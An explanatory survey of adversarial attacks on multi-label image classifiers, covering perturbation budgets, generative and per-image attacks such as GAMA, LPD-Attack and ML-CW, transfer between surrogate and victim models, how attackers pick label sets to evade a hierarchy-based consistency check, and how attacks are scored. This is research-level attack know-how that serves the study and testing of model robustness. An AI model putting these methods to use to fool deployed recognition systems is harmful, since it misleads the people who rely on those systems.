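# Generative adversarial attacks on natural scenes with several objects

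## Scenes with several objects and the models that read them

An adversarial attack on an image-recognition model is a deliberate change to a picture, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes the model mislabel it. For example, the model might label a person on a bicycle as a dog and a car. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that such pictures could fool deep neural networks. Most research since then has used photographs with one main object. Street scenes and living rooms rarely have just one, and the models that analyse them return several labels at once. Research on attacks on such scenes is a small branch of the field and uses mostly the vocabulary of the single-object work.

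### Perturbations and budgets

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The attacker adds a perturbation, δ, which consists of one positive or negative number for each of those values. The budget, ε (epsilon), is the most that any single value may change. The perturbation must therefore satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change anywhere in the image.

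If a pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 4, and the budget is 10, the attacker can change red to any value from 190 to 210 and green to any value from 110 to 130. Blue can rise to 14 but fall only to 0, because image files don't store negative colour values. Attack software therefore clips the result to the valid range. The attacker could submit (210, 110, 14), but (200, 120, 15) would break the rule even though red and green are unchanged, because blue has moved by 11.

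The cap applies to each colour value separately, with no further limit on the total change. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and an attack can shift all of them by 10 at once in a coordinated pattern that misleads the model.

Some papers divide every value by 255, so a budget of 10 appears as 10/255, or about 0.039. Budgets also differ between papers, and a success rate means little without its budget. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) attacked VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and changed its classification of 66.9% of test images at a budget of 7, 80.8% at 10 and 88.5% at 13.

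### One winning label or many separate decisions

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class. What happens to the scores next separates the two main families of model.

A single-label classifier passes them through the softmax function, which turns the score z of class i into exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The results add up to 1, and the class with the largest share wins. A multi-label classifier typically converts each score on its own, with 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ)), and reports every class whose result passes a threshold, often 0.5. Suppose a model looks at a person on a bicycle and computes these scores:

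| Class | Raw score | Softmax share | Separate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| bicycle | 2 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| dog | −2 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

The single-label model answers "person". The multi-label model answers "person: yes, bicycle: yes, dog: no".

If an attacker lowers the person score from 3 to −1 and leaves the other scores alone, the bicycle's share under softmax rises to 0.94, the answer changes from person to bicycle, and the attack counts as a complete success. In the multi-label model, the person's probability drops to 0.27 and that label disappears, but the bicycle stays at 0.88, so the output still contains one of the two true labels. The attacker would also have to lower the bicycle score to remove every true label, and raise the dog score above the threshold to add a false one. With 20 classes, a single-label model has 20 possible answers, while a multi-label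 model has 2²⁰, a little over a million.

An object detector also locates objects, returning a box, a class and a confidence score for each one it finds. NIST considers detectors harder to attack than classifiers because the attacker has to evade recognition in multiple boxes of different scales.

### The datasets

ImageNet is the standard dataset for single-label classification. The usual version has 1,000 classes, and each picture has one label, normally for its main object. A picture may well contain other objects, but training and scoring use only that one label.

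Pascal VOC has 20 everyday classes, including person, bicycle, sofa, bottle and dog. MS-COCO has 80, with a counterpart for every VOC class, sometimes under another name ("couch" for "sofa"). In both datasets, an image's label is a row of zeros and ones, one per class. A VOC photograph of a cyclist would have a 1 for person, a 1 for bicycle and 18 zeros.

The two main papers on this subject are *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) and *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks* (Aich, Li and colleagues, 2022). For VOC, both use the combined 2007 and 2012 training and validation images for training and the 2007 test set for testing. For MS-COCO, both use the 2017 training and validation sets. Multi-label models make many mistakes on these images even without an attack. On a scale where 100 means predicted and true labels match perfectly,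 the six classifiers in the GAMA experiments averaged 82.7 on clean VOC images and 66.6 on clean MS-COCO images, so a score of 40 after an attack is a much larger drop on VOC than on MS-COCO.

### Surrogates, victims and transfer

The victim is the model that the attacker wants to fool. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim, including its weights, and can compute its gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how the model's error would change if that value rose slightly. Few real attackers have this access. NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason for studying white-box attacks.

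In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the victim model's internals. The attacker can send the victim many queries and learn from its replies, or build the perturbation on a surrogate, a model the attacker does hold, and hope that it also fools the victim. The second approach is a transfer attack, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) distinguishes from the first because it sends the victim no queries while building the perturbation. Generative attacks on scenes are transfer attacks, but the literature on them uses "black-box" broadly. Aich, Ta and colleagues apply the term whenever the victim differs from the surrogate in either its model or its data, so an attacker who knows the victim's training set can still count as a black-box attacker.

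Adversarial images made to fool one model often fool others, but the success rate varies widely. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred attacks under common conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a perturbation budget of 16. Images made with I-FGSM, one of the oldest attacks, fooled the surrogate used to make them, a ResNet-50, 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, 7.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models lack.

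Researchers are still studying why attacks transfer between models at all. NIST cites work suggesting that separately trained models learn partly overlapping boundaries between classes. It also cites a study that found transfer depends mainly on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. These findings don't let an attacker know beforehand that a given image will work, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) names the lack of any guarantee as an important disadvantage of transfer attacks. For a tester, a failed transfer attack is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe.

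### One image at a time, or a trained generator

I-FGSM is a per-image attack. It starts from the clean picture and repeats one step:

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇L(f(x_t), y)) )

Here f is the surrogate, y the correct label, L the model's error and α the step size. Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that increases the error, then clips the total change to the budget. Wang and colleagues used an α of 1.6 in their tests, so ten steps could reach the budget of 16. The whole computation has to be repeated for each new picture.

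In a generative attack, the attacker first trains a second network, the generator, on a large set of images. For each image, the generator produces a perturbation, software limits it to the budget, and the surrogate, whose weights stay fixed, processes the perturbed image. Training then adjusts the generator so that its next perturbation does more harm. Once training ends, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate, and the generator can perturb any new image in a single pass.

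A generator can be much faster than a per-image attack. Poursaeed and colleagues report 0.28 milliseconds per image, against several minutes for the strong per-image method they compare with. That figure looks optimistic, because they report 336 milliseconds for larger street scenes with the same type of generator, and the difference in image size would not explain so wide a gap. Even 336 milliseconds is far less than several minutes. However, a single-step per-image attack is also fast, and a generator must first be trained, which for GAMA took about one hour on VOC and ten on MS-COCO with one graphics card. A generator may therefore save a great deal of time on fifty thousand images, but it saves none on five.

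Speed on large batches is now a safer argument for generators than better transfer, which their advocates also claim. They argue that a generator learns from many images and so picks up weaknesses that models share, whereas a per-image attack uses only one. Aich, Ta and colleagues even treat poor transfer as inherent to per-image attacks. That was a fair description of I-FGSM, but in the 2026 comparison the best per-image method, OPS, started from the same ResNet-50 and fooled VGG-16 98.8% of the time and the vision transformer 90.6%.

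### CLIP and the co-occurrence matrix

Two further tools come up only because scenes contain related objects. The first is CLIP, a model from OpenAI trained on about 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It has two halves, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the version GAMA uses). Training pulled the vectors of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. The cosine of the angle between a sentence's vector and a picture's vector measures how well the two match, and a value closer to 1 means a better match.

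Aich, Ta and colleagues compare, for example, the CLIP vector of a photograph of a sofa and a bottle with the vectors of several short texts, each naming two classes. The least similar text is "car and bicycle". An attacker can use its vector to represent a scene the photograph does not show, without training a model. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) compares seven attacks on current multimodal models, which take both images and text, and all seven still use an OpenAI CLIP model as a surrogate.

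The co-occurrence matrix is a table with one row and one column per class. A cell holds 1 if at least one training image contains both classes and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training set has just three pictures: a person with a bicycle, a sofa with a bottle, and a person on a sofa. The cell for person and bottle holds 0 because no picture contains both.

| | person | bicycle | sofa | bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
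| **person** | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **bicycle** | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| **sofa** | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **bottle** | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The 0 for person and bottle shows the main weakness, since people and bottles do appear together outside these three pictures. The binary form also discards frequency, so a pair that appears once counts the same as one that appears ten thousand times. The table also records only pairs. A table of triples for the 80 MS-COCO classes would need 512,000 cells instead of 6,400, and Aich, Ta and colleagues list the restriction to pairs among the limitations of their method.

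### How the subject arose

In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to produce adversarial images for handwritten digits and ImageNet, before the methods that later work compares itself with had appeared. Their training penalised large changes but, as Poursaeed and colleagues point out, set no fixed bound on them. Poursaeed and colleagues added the bound in their own method, GAP, published in 2018. Three successors, CDA (2019), TAP (2021) and BIA (2022), kept to single-object images but changed what the generator learns to disrupt. Papers don't use these names consistently. Wang and colleagues list TAP as LTP and use "TAP" for an unrelated per-image attack.

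Meanwhile, researchers had developed attacks on multi-label classifiers, all of them crafted separately for each image. Aich, Li and colleagues cite three, including one that treats the task as a linear programming problem and one aimed at the model's top few labels.

A group at the University of California, Riverside combined the two lines of work in 2022 by training generators on VOC and MS-COCO scenes against multi-label surrogate classifiers. One of its two papers introduced LPD-Attack, which exploits differences between patches of the same image, and the other introduced GAMA, which uses CLIP. The group presented each as the first generative attack to learn from multi-object scenes, but Poursaeed and colleagues had earlier trained generators on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, to fool a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. The narrower claim that the group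 was the first to train generators against multi-label classifiers is better supported. Five researchers co-wrote both Riverside papers, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

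## Choosing which labels to change and what the attacker knows

An attacker trying to fool a single-label classifier chooses between causing any wrong prediction and causing a particular one. A multi-label classifier makes a separate prediction for every class, so the attacker has to decide what should happen to each prediction. Someone testing such a model has to make the same decisions, because an attack that reliably hides one object may rarely hide five.

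### Possible goals

The table shows what an attacker might aim for when a classifier with the 20 VOC classes correctly labels a photograph "person" and "bicycle".

| Goal | Labels after a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Cause any error | anything except exactly person and bicycle |
| Hide one object | bicycle |
| Hide every object | none |
| Add an absent object | person, bicycle, sheep |
| Add as many as possible | all 20 classes |
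| Replace the true labels | car, dog |
| Invert every label | the 18 classes other than person and bicycle |
| Produce a chosen set | person, dog |

"Changing every label" can mean two things. In what researchers call the extreme attack, the attacker inverts all 20 answers, so the classifier has to report 18 objects that are absent. Generative attacks on scenes have a milder aim. In the LPD-Attack paper, Aich and colleagues aim to replace labels such as "person" and "bicycle" with others such as "car" and "dog". Their formula is weaker than this description because it requires only that the list of labels differ before and after the attack, so losing "bicycle" alone would satisfy it.

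Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, gave an early definition covering most of these goals. The attacker chooses a set A of labels to change and a set B of labels to keep, and doesn't care about the rest. The attacker doesn't need to specify new values for the labels in A, because each label has only two possible values. To hide the bicycle without changing any other label, the attacker puts "bicycle" in A and the other 19 classes in B.

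With 20 classes, there are 1,048,576 possible label sets, and all but one are wrong for any given image. If the attacker can also leave labels out of both A and B, each class has three options, which gives about 3.5 billion possible instructions. With the 80 classes of MS-COCO, there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ label sets, even without the third option.

Most of these sets are of no interest, but even a modest selection is too large to handle one by one. For example, there are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 VOC classes. A per-image attack can take a new goal each time it runs, but a generator is normally trained for a fixed goal. GAMA took about an hour to train on VOC, so training one generator for each set of five would take about 21 months at that rate.

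### How labels depend on one another

A multi-label classifier computes all its scores from the same pixels and with largely the same network, so a perturbation meant to change one label's score tends to change others.

*Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021) uses two labels and straight decision boundaries to explain how an attack on one label can affect another. As a numerical example, suppose an image consists of two values, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is the person score and x₂ is the bicycle score. The perturbation (−2, 0) lowers the person score by 2 and does not change the bicycle score. But suppose people and bicycles often appeared together in training, and the model learned 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ as its bicycle score. The same perturbation then also lowers the bicycle score by 1.6.

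This link helps an attacker who wants to hide both objects. A perturbation of length 2 can now lower each score by 1.9, compared with 1.4 when the scores were unrelated. The link hinders an attacker who wants to hide the person and keep the bicycle. The perturbation then has to leave the bicycle score unchanged, as (−1.2, 1.6) does, and it lowers the person score by only 1.2 instead of 2.

Yang and colleagues conclude that learning which labels go together makes a classifier more accurate on clean images but easier to attack on many labels at once. For linear classifiers, they prove an upper limit on the expected error under attack, and the limit rises as the boundaries of different labels line up. A higher limit doesn't by itself make a model more vulnerable, but their experiments, which included deep networks, showed the same trade-off.

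The usual way to protect the labels an attack isn't targeting is to add a second term to its objective that rewards keeping them unchanged. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on a model with the 9,600 labels of the OpenImages dataset. They found that the gradient of the second term often pointed nearly opposite to the gradient for the target labels, so the two largely cancelled out. The attack's success rate fell sharply as the number of target labels grew. They suspect the cause is spurious correlations between labels that the model learned in training.

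Their remedy is the same kind of step as (−1.2, 1.6) in the example. At each step they take the direction that would change the target labels and remove the part that would alter the combined error on all the others. This keeps the combined error only approximately constant, and only for small steps. The error on each label can still change, so one non-target label can become less certain while another becomes more certain.

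Other researchers try to exploit the dependence between labels. Ma, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation* that attacks which ignore label correlations use larger perturbations than necessary.

### Attacks computed for one image

Song and colleagues turned their definition into four per-image attacks. Instead of working within a fixed budget, all four look for the smallest perturbation r that satisfies the attacker's instructions:

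minimise ‖r‖ so that every label in A changes and every label in B stays the same.

ML-CW replaces the strict conditions with a penalty in the objective for each label on the wrong side of its threshold, and searches for a penalty weight that balances success against the size of the change to the image. ML-DP treats the model as linear around the current image, solves the resulting equations, updates the image and repeats. Rank I and Rank II don't use thresholds, and instead aim to score the labels meant to be present above those meant to be absent. Rank II adds further rules, for example that a label the attacker wants to hide must score below the labels that were already absent.

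The tests used a classifier based on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, and included only images for which it had predicted every label correctly. The table gives the percentage of target labels that changed on VOC 2007. In the first column, each image's targets were one present and one absent label, chosen at random, and the attacks had to preserve the other 18. FGS is a one-step attack included for comparison.

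| Attack | One present, one absent | All 20 labels | Hide "person" | Add "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-CW | 95 | 45 | 93 | 92 |
| Rank II | 100 | 12 | 100 | 85 |
| Rank I | 81 | 16 | 2 | 17 |
| ML-DP | 29 | 8 | – | – |
| FGS | 10 | 6 | – | – |

Rank I almost never hid the person because the optimisation stopped once "person" ranked below the other true labels, even if the person score was still far above the threshold. Rank II had a similar but smaller problem with sheep. Most images contain few objects, so "sheep" could reach the top of the ranking without reaching a score of 0.5.

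Inverting all 20 labels was the hardest task on VOC 2007, where ML-CW inverted 45% of them, compared with 95% on VOC 2012. The two datasets have the same classes, so the number of labels can't explain the gap, and neither figure reliably shows how well inverting every label would work elsewhere. The perturbations were also fragile, as saving the altered pictures as JPEG files moved many of the predictions back towards their original values.

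In 2020, Zhou and colleagues published a variant, MLA-LP, that minimises the largest change to any pixel value. It approximates the model as linear, so the conditions on the labels and the limit on the pixels both become linear inequalities, and a standard linear-programming solver can find the best solution if one exists. When related labels have to move in different directions, the conditions can contradict each other, leaving no solution. In the 2024 tests by Mahmood and Elhamifar, with a budget of about 2.5, MLA-LP changed a single chosen label in 56% of VOC images on one classifier and in 16% and 19% on two others, where competing attacks reached 99% or more. When it worked, it changed very few other labels. It found no solution on OpenImages.

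Many applications show only a model's k highest-scoring labels. TkML-AP, an attack Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes which labels make that list. An attacker can remove "person" from the list without lowering its score by raising the scores of k absent classes above it. Hu and colleagues also made a version that uses one perturbation for many images.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, tested how many labels an attacker can switch on at once. They ran nine attacks on two classifiers and four datasets, raising the required number of labels in stages. On MS-COCO, the stages were 2, 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, 65 and all 80 labels. Single-step attacks rarely got past the first few stages. On ML-GCN, a classifier with an explicit graph of label relations, the best iterative attack, MI-FGSM, made the model report all 80 classes in every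 test image. On the other classifier, built by Song and colleagues, ML-CW reached 65 classes in every image, but no attack reached 80.

The model with the explicit graph was easier to flood, but this doesn't clearly support Yang and colleagues, because the two classifiers differ in many other ways and the second was also trained to use relations between labels. The ranking of the attacks is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues gave MI-FGSM a step size five times that of PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, with the same maximum of 40 steps, so MI-FGSM's lead may come partly from larger perturbations.

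The choice of images is a more general problem. Liu and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, attacked only images that the model had labelled without error, and such images tend to be simple. Their test images averaged 1.3 labels on VOC 2007 and 1.6 on MS-COCO, so many of these "multi-label" tests involved a single object.

### Keeping the remaining labels consistent

Even when an attacker hides exactly the intended label, the remaining labels may reveal the attack. In *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022) trained classifiers that report broad classes as well as specific ones. They took the broad classes from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. This increased the number of classes from 20 to 35 for VOC and from 80 to 116 for NUS-WIDE, a collection of web photographs. In one example,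 an attack removed "bicycle" but left "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle", although the model no longer reported any specific vehicle.

A simple rule can catch this by requiring the model to report at least one class directly below any broad class it reports. As written, the rule wouldn't catch the opposite error, reporting a bicycle without a vehicle, which Mahmood and Elhamifar also mention as a sign of attack.

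An attacker who knows the hierarchy can avoid detection by changing more labels. The method moves up the hierarchy from the target and adds each broader class to the list of labels to switch off, unless another class below it is still present. If the photograph shows a bicycle and no other vehicle, the attacker has to hide "bicycle", "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" together. If there is also a car, hiding "bicycle" is enough, because the car is also a wheeled vehicle and a vehicle. The same procedure runs downwards when the target is itself a broad class. Mahmood and Elhamifar later called the result the consistent target set.

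They compared four attacks on one randomly chosen label, with ML-GCN as the victim and its gradients available to the attacker. An attack counts as undetected in the table if all of the model's labels passed the check. The figures are percentages of attacked images.

| Labels changed | Other labels | VOC: success | VOC: undetected success | NUS-WIDE: success | NUS-WIDE: undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
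| target only | free to change | 100 | 28 | 100 | 5 |
| target only | kept fixed | 99 | 5 | 98 | 16 |
| consistent set | free to change | 100 | 55 | 100 | 16 |
| consistent set | kept fixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On VOC, the attack that changed only the target label was the easiest to detect. If the attack removes "bicycle" and keeps every other label, "wheeled vehicle" is usually left with no other label to support it.

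The attack and the check used the same hierarchy, which helps explain the perfect score in the last row. A defender with a different source of knowledge, such as a record of which objects normally appear together, might still detect the attack. The detection rates cover only attacked images, so they don't measure how often the check would raise a false alarm on a clean one. A standard VOC classifier also has no broad classes to check.

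The advantage also depends on the set-up. In the 2024 tests, again on VOC and ML-GCN, the attack that kept all other labels fixed produced consistent output in 69% of images, up from 5% in 2022. The improved consistent attack reached 99%. The later tests used a budget two and a half times as large and averaged over all target classes. Either change could account for some of the difference.

### One perturbation for any set of labels

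All the attacks so far, except one version of TkML-AP, compute a perturbation from scratch for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to many images. Applying it takes one addition per pixel value, which is even less computation than running a generator. For a multi-label classifier, though, each set of labels seems to need its own pattern.

Mahmood and Elhamifar (2025), in *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations*, begin with the expensive solution. For a set Ω of labels to attack, they look for the pattern u that maximises

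Σ H_k(u) − γ Σ R_q(u).

The first sum runs over the labels in Ω, and H_k is the classifier's average error on label k after u is added to the images. The second sum runs over all other labels, and R_q is a penalty that applies when label q changes. The number γ sets the weight of these penalties. Mahmood and Elhamifar use the name "oracle" for the method of solving this separately for every Ω. It gives the best results but is impractical because there are so many sets. The 25 NUS-WIDE classes in their experiments allow 53,130 sets of five.

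Their shortcut rests on an independence assumption: the pattern for a set is the sum of one pattern per label,

u_Ω = Σ uᵢ, for every label i in Ω.

The individual patterns must also be at right angles to one another, so that no pattern repeats part of another. This assumption applies only to the perturbations, so people and bicycles can still appear together in scenes any number of times. The sum of five patterns could reach five times the budget, so the software clips it to the limit.

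Training one pattern per label and adding the patterns together doesn't work. On OpenImages, a single pattern hid its label in 97.6% of images, but the sum of two patterns succeeded in only 29.6% and the sum of five in 0.4%. A pattern that hides the "person" label on its own can fail once the "vehicle" pattern is added.

Mahmood and Elhamifar therefore train each pattern in the presence of the others. Take three labels: person, vehicle and animal. To train the person pattern, the program draws random amounts of the other two, for example 0.4 of vehicle and none of animal, and forms

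v = u_person + 0.4 u_vehicle + 0 u_animal.

It then adjusts the patterns so that v hides the person but leaves the "animal" label unchanged, because v contains no animal pattern. The next round mixes the patterns in different amounts. After many rounds, the person pattern should work whatever else is in the mixture.

The points reachable from u_person by adding non-negative amounts of the other patterns form a convex cone with its tip at u_person. Training samples points from this cone, and the goal is for all of them to hide the person. The same is done for the vehicle with the cone that starts at u_vehicle. The sum u_person + u_vehicle lies in both cones, so it should hide both objects.

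Training has to cover every class but not every combination of classes, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of classes. For the 100 OpenImages classes in the experiments, the attacker stores 100 patterns instead of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). Success isn't guaranteed, however, because random sampling covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

The next table gives the percentage of OpenImages pictures in which every target label changed, at a budget of about 13. NAG is an existing generator that Mahmood and Elhamifar adapted to take the target classes as input.

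| Method | 1 label | 2 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, trained for each set | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| Sum of separately trained patterns | 97.6 | 29.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| NAG | 95.9 | 92.1 | 89.7 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Compositional method | 97.3 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 |

The compositional method nearly matches the oracle even for 20 labels. The generator NAG, trained on one label at a time, changed all 20 labels in 84% of images, although Mahmood and Elhamifar write that generative attacks would be ineffective on combinations not seen in training. NAG had somewhat more side effects, changing 1.84% of the other labels, compared with 1.67% for the compositional method.

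On NUS-WIDE and MS-COCO, with sets of up to five labels, the compositional method again came closest to the oracle, but side effects were much larger on these datasets. With five target labels on MS-COCO, the method changed 9.6% of the labels that should have stayed the same on one classifier and 10.5% on another, while the oracle changed 8.7% and 9.8%.

The compositional method comes close to the oracle only when the budget is fairly large, evidently because each pattern has to work alongside all the others. For single labels on NUS-WIDE, the compositional method succeeded in 97.6% of images at a budget of 13, and the oracle in 98.9%. The rates fell to 84.2% and 94.9% at a budget of about 8, and to 38.5% and 63.5% at about 2.5.

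Transfer was uneven. Mahmood and Elhamifar tried each pattern on a second classifier, using two models called ASL and ML-Decoder, and concluded that different models often share the same vulnerable regions. Their results support this only in part:

| Dataset | Surrogate → victim | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | ASL → ML-Decoder | 89.9 | 78.4 | 75.4 |
| NUS-WIDE | ML-Decoder → ASL | 33.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
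| MS-COCO | ASL → ML-Decoder | 42.9 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| MS-COCO | ML-Decoder → ASL | 64.8 | 34.5 | 21.2 |

An attacker without access to the victim could thus rely on the method in one of the four cases. Mahmood and Elhamifar counted success on images that contained all the target classes, so they tested hiding chosen sets of objects but not adding them, though "any set of labels" might suggest both.

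### What the attacker can see and know

Most of the attacks above compute gradients of the model they attack. Query attacks use only the model's outputs. Some services return a score for each label, while others return only the labels.

In *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks from multi-class to multi-label models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adapted eight well-known query attacks from single-label to multi-label classifiers. Three use scores and five use only the predicted labels. The adapted attacks worked for most goals but not for the extreme attack. When the goal was to hide every label, most succeeded in more than 60% of cases on ML-GCN and more than 30% on the classifier of Song and colleagues. Success varied from goal to goal, which Chen and colleagues attribute to correlations between labels. Restricting access to the model therefore offers limited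 protection against hiding objects, and a tester can infer little about one goal from a result for another.

Researchers are also designing query attacks for multi-label models. *Multilabel black-box adversarial attacks only with predicted labels* presents two attacks that work without scores, one of which evolves a population of candidate perturbations. In *GSBAK*, Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025) use scores to attack a model's top K labels without a surrogate model.

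Generative attacks on scenes are transfer attacks, so their success depends on how closely the surrogate model resembles the victim model. In the LPD-Attack paper, Aich and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge and illustrate them with an attacker who trains a generator on VOC images against a ResNet-152 multi-label classifier.

| Level | Model | Dataset | Task | Example of a victim |
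|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | the same ResNet-152, multi-label, on VOC |
| Black-box | unknown | known | known | VGG-19, multi-label, on VOC |
| Strict black-box | unknown | unknown | known | VGG-19, multi-label, on MS-COCO |
| Extreme black-box | unknown | unknown | unknown | VGG-16, single-label, on ImageNet |

At the third level, the attacker doesn't have the victim's training images, which few outsiders would have. The victim recognises 80 classes, 60 of which have no counterpart among the surrogate's labels, so the generator has to disrupt objects from classes that were not labelled in its training.

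Aich and colleagues regard the fourth level as the most realistic, because a real attacker may know nothing about the victim. The attacker knows least at this level, but its goal may be easier than at the third. It has only one label to change when the victim is an ImageNet model, whereas at the third level it may have several to remove. So a higher success rate at the fourth level than at the third wouldn't show that the attack works better against an unknown victim.

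Real attackers also don't always fit one of the four levels. A company might retrain a public ResNet-152 on its own private photographs. An outside attacker could then know the architecture and the task but not the data, and might also be able to query the model. A tester would have to state each of these facts separately to describe that case.

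## Scoring an attack when an image has several labels

An attack on a single-label classifier is easy to score because each answer is either right or wrong. A multi-label classifier can be partly right, and researchers give partial credit in several ways. The choice of formula can determine whether the same attack looks very effective or harmless.

### What "Hamming score" stands for

In the GAMA paper, Aich and colleagues score multi-label victims with the "Hamming score". In the LPD-Attack paper, Aich and colleagues call their measure "accuracy". Neither paper prints a formula, but both cite the same two works, a 2010 literature survey by Mohammad Sorower and Godbole and Sarawagi (2004), in *Discriminative Methods for Multi-labeled Classification*, a paper on sorting text documents. If Y is the set of true labels and Z the set of predicted ones, the formula behind these citations is

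overlap score = |Y ∩ Z| / |Y ∪ Z|,

averaged over all test images. Tsoumakas and Katakis (2006), in *Multi-Label Classification*, attribute it to Godbole and Sarawagi under the name "accuracy". Dernoncourt, in *Getting the accuracy for multi label prediction in scikit learn*, a question on a programming forum, finds the same formula in Sorower's survey and calls "Hamming score" the less ambiguous name.

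The name "Hamming score" is ambiguous too. The Hamming loss is a different, well-established measure. Scikit-learn's documentation page *sklearn.metrics.hamming_loss* defines it as the fraction of labels predicted incorrectly, which for L classes is the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions divided by L. A reader could easily take the Hamming score to be one minus this loss, which is per-class accuracy, and CloudFactory's wiki page *Hamming score* uses the term that way. "Accuracy" is ambiguous as well. Dernoncourt's question arose because scikit-learn's accuracy function counts a multi-label prediction as correct only when every label is right.

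The 2022 papers report clean scores for the same three architectures that agree to within 0.01 points on both datasets, so "Hamming score" and "accuracy" are almost certainly the same measure. It can't be per-class accuracy, because GAMA lowered one VOC classifier's score to 5.9. A per-class accuracy that low would mean about 19 wrong decisions out of 20 on a typical image, and even an attack that hid every object would leave per-class accuracy above 90. The scores rule out exact match less clearly, so that question has to be settled from the citations.

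### One photograph under three formulas

The table gives scores for several possible outputs for a photograph of a person on a bicycle, using the 20 VOC classes. Exact match is 1 if the predicted set of labels equals the true set and 0 otherwise.

| Predicted labels | Overlap score | Exact match | Per-class accuracy | Missed labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person, bicycle | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
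| person, bicycle, dog | 0.67 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 1 |
| person | 0.50 | 0 | 95% | 1 | 0 |
| person, dog | 0.33 | 0 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 90% | 2 | 0 |
| dog, car | 0 | 0 | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| all 20 classes | 0.10 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 18 |
| the 18 absent classes | 0 | 0 | 0% | 2 | 18 |

An empty output, "dog, car" and a complete inversion all have an overlap score of 0, because none of them contains a true label. LPD-Attack is meant to replace true labels with false ones, but an attack that only emptied the output would score just as well. A low overlap score is therefore evidence that true labels disappeared, but not of what replaced them.

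Precision and recall, which Godbole and Sarawagi also used, separate the two kinds of error. Recall is |Y ∩ Z| / |Y|, the share of true labels that the model found, and precision is |Y ∩ Z| / |Z|, the share of its reported labels that are true. For "dog, car" both are 0. For the empty output, recall is 0 and precision is 0/0, which is undefined, so software has to fill in a value. Counts of missed and false labels, as in the last two columns, avoid this problem.

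Per-class accuracy distinguishes these outputs, but it makes most attacks look weak. Hiding both objects lowers the model's score by only 10 points, because the model still gets credit for not reporting the 18 absent classes, such as sheep and sofa. Tsoumakas and Katakis define the label density of a dataset as the average number of labels per image divided by the number of classes. If an attack hid every object in every image, per-class accuracy would still equal one minus the density, or 92.5% for a dataset with 20 classes and 1.5 labels per image. For a photograph with two true labels and the 9,600 OpenImages classes, an empty output scores 99.98%.

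Exact match has the opposite fault. HiParis Summer School (2023) describes a song whose only true label is "sad-lonely" and a model that adds "angry-aggressive". With six possible labels, the Hamming loss is 1/6, but exact match counts the song as a complete failure. Exact match suits a tester who wants to cause any error at all. It also gives models with many classes lower scores even before an attack. A model that gets each class right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would label 82% of images perfectly with 20 classes and 45% with 80.

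The overlap score is undefined when an image has no true labels and the model reports none, because the formula gives 0/0. One reply to Dernoncourt's question counts this case as 1, and another points out that a programmer could just as well choose 0. MS-COCO contains a few images with no labelled objects, so two programs can give slightly different scores for identical predictions.

### Measures based on ranking

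The measures above depend on the threshold at which the model reports a class. Average precision doesn't use one. For each class, the tester sorts all test images by the model's score for that class, and then computes

AP = (1/P) Σ precision(k),

where P is the number of images that really contain the class, k runs over the positions of those images in the ranking, and precision(k) is the share of true images among the first k. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of AP over all classes. Some benchmarks use slightly different versions of the sum.

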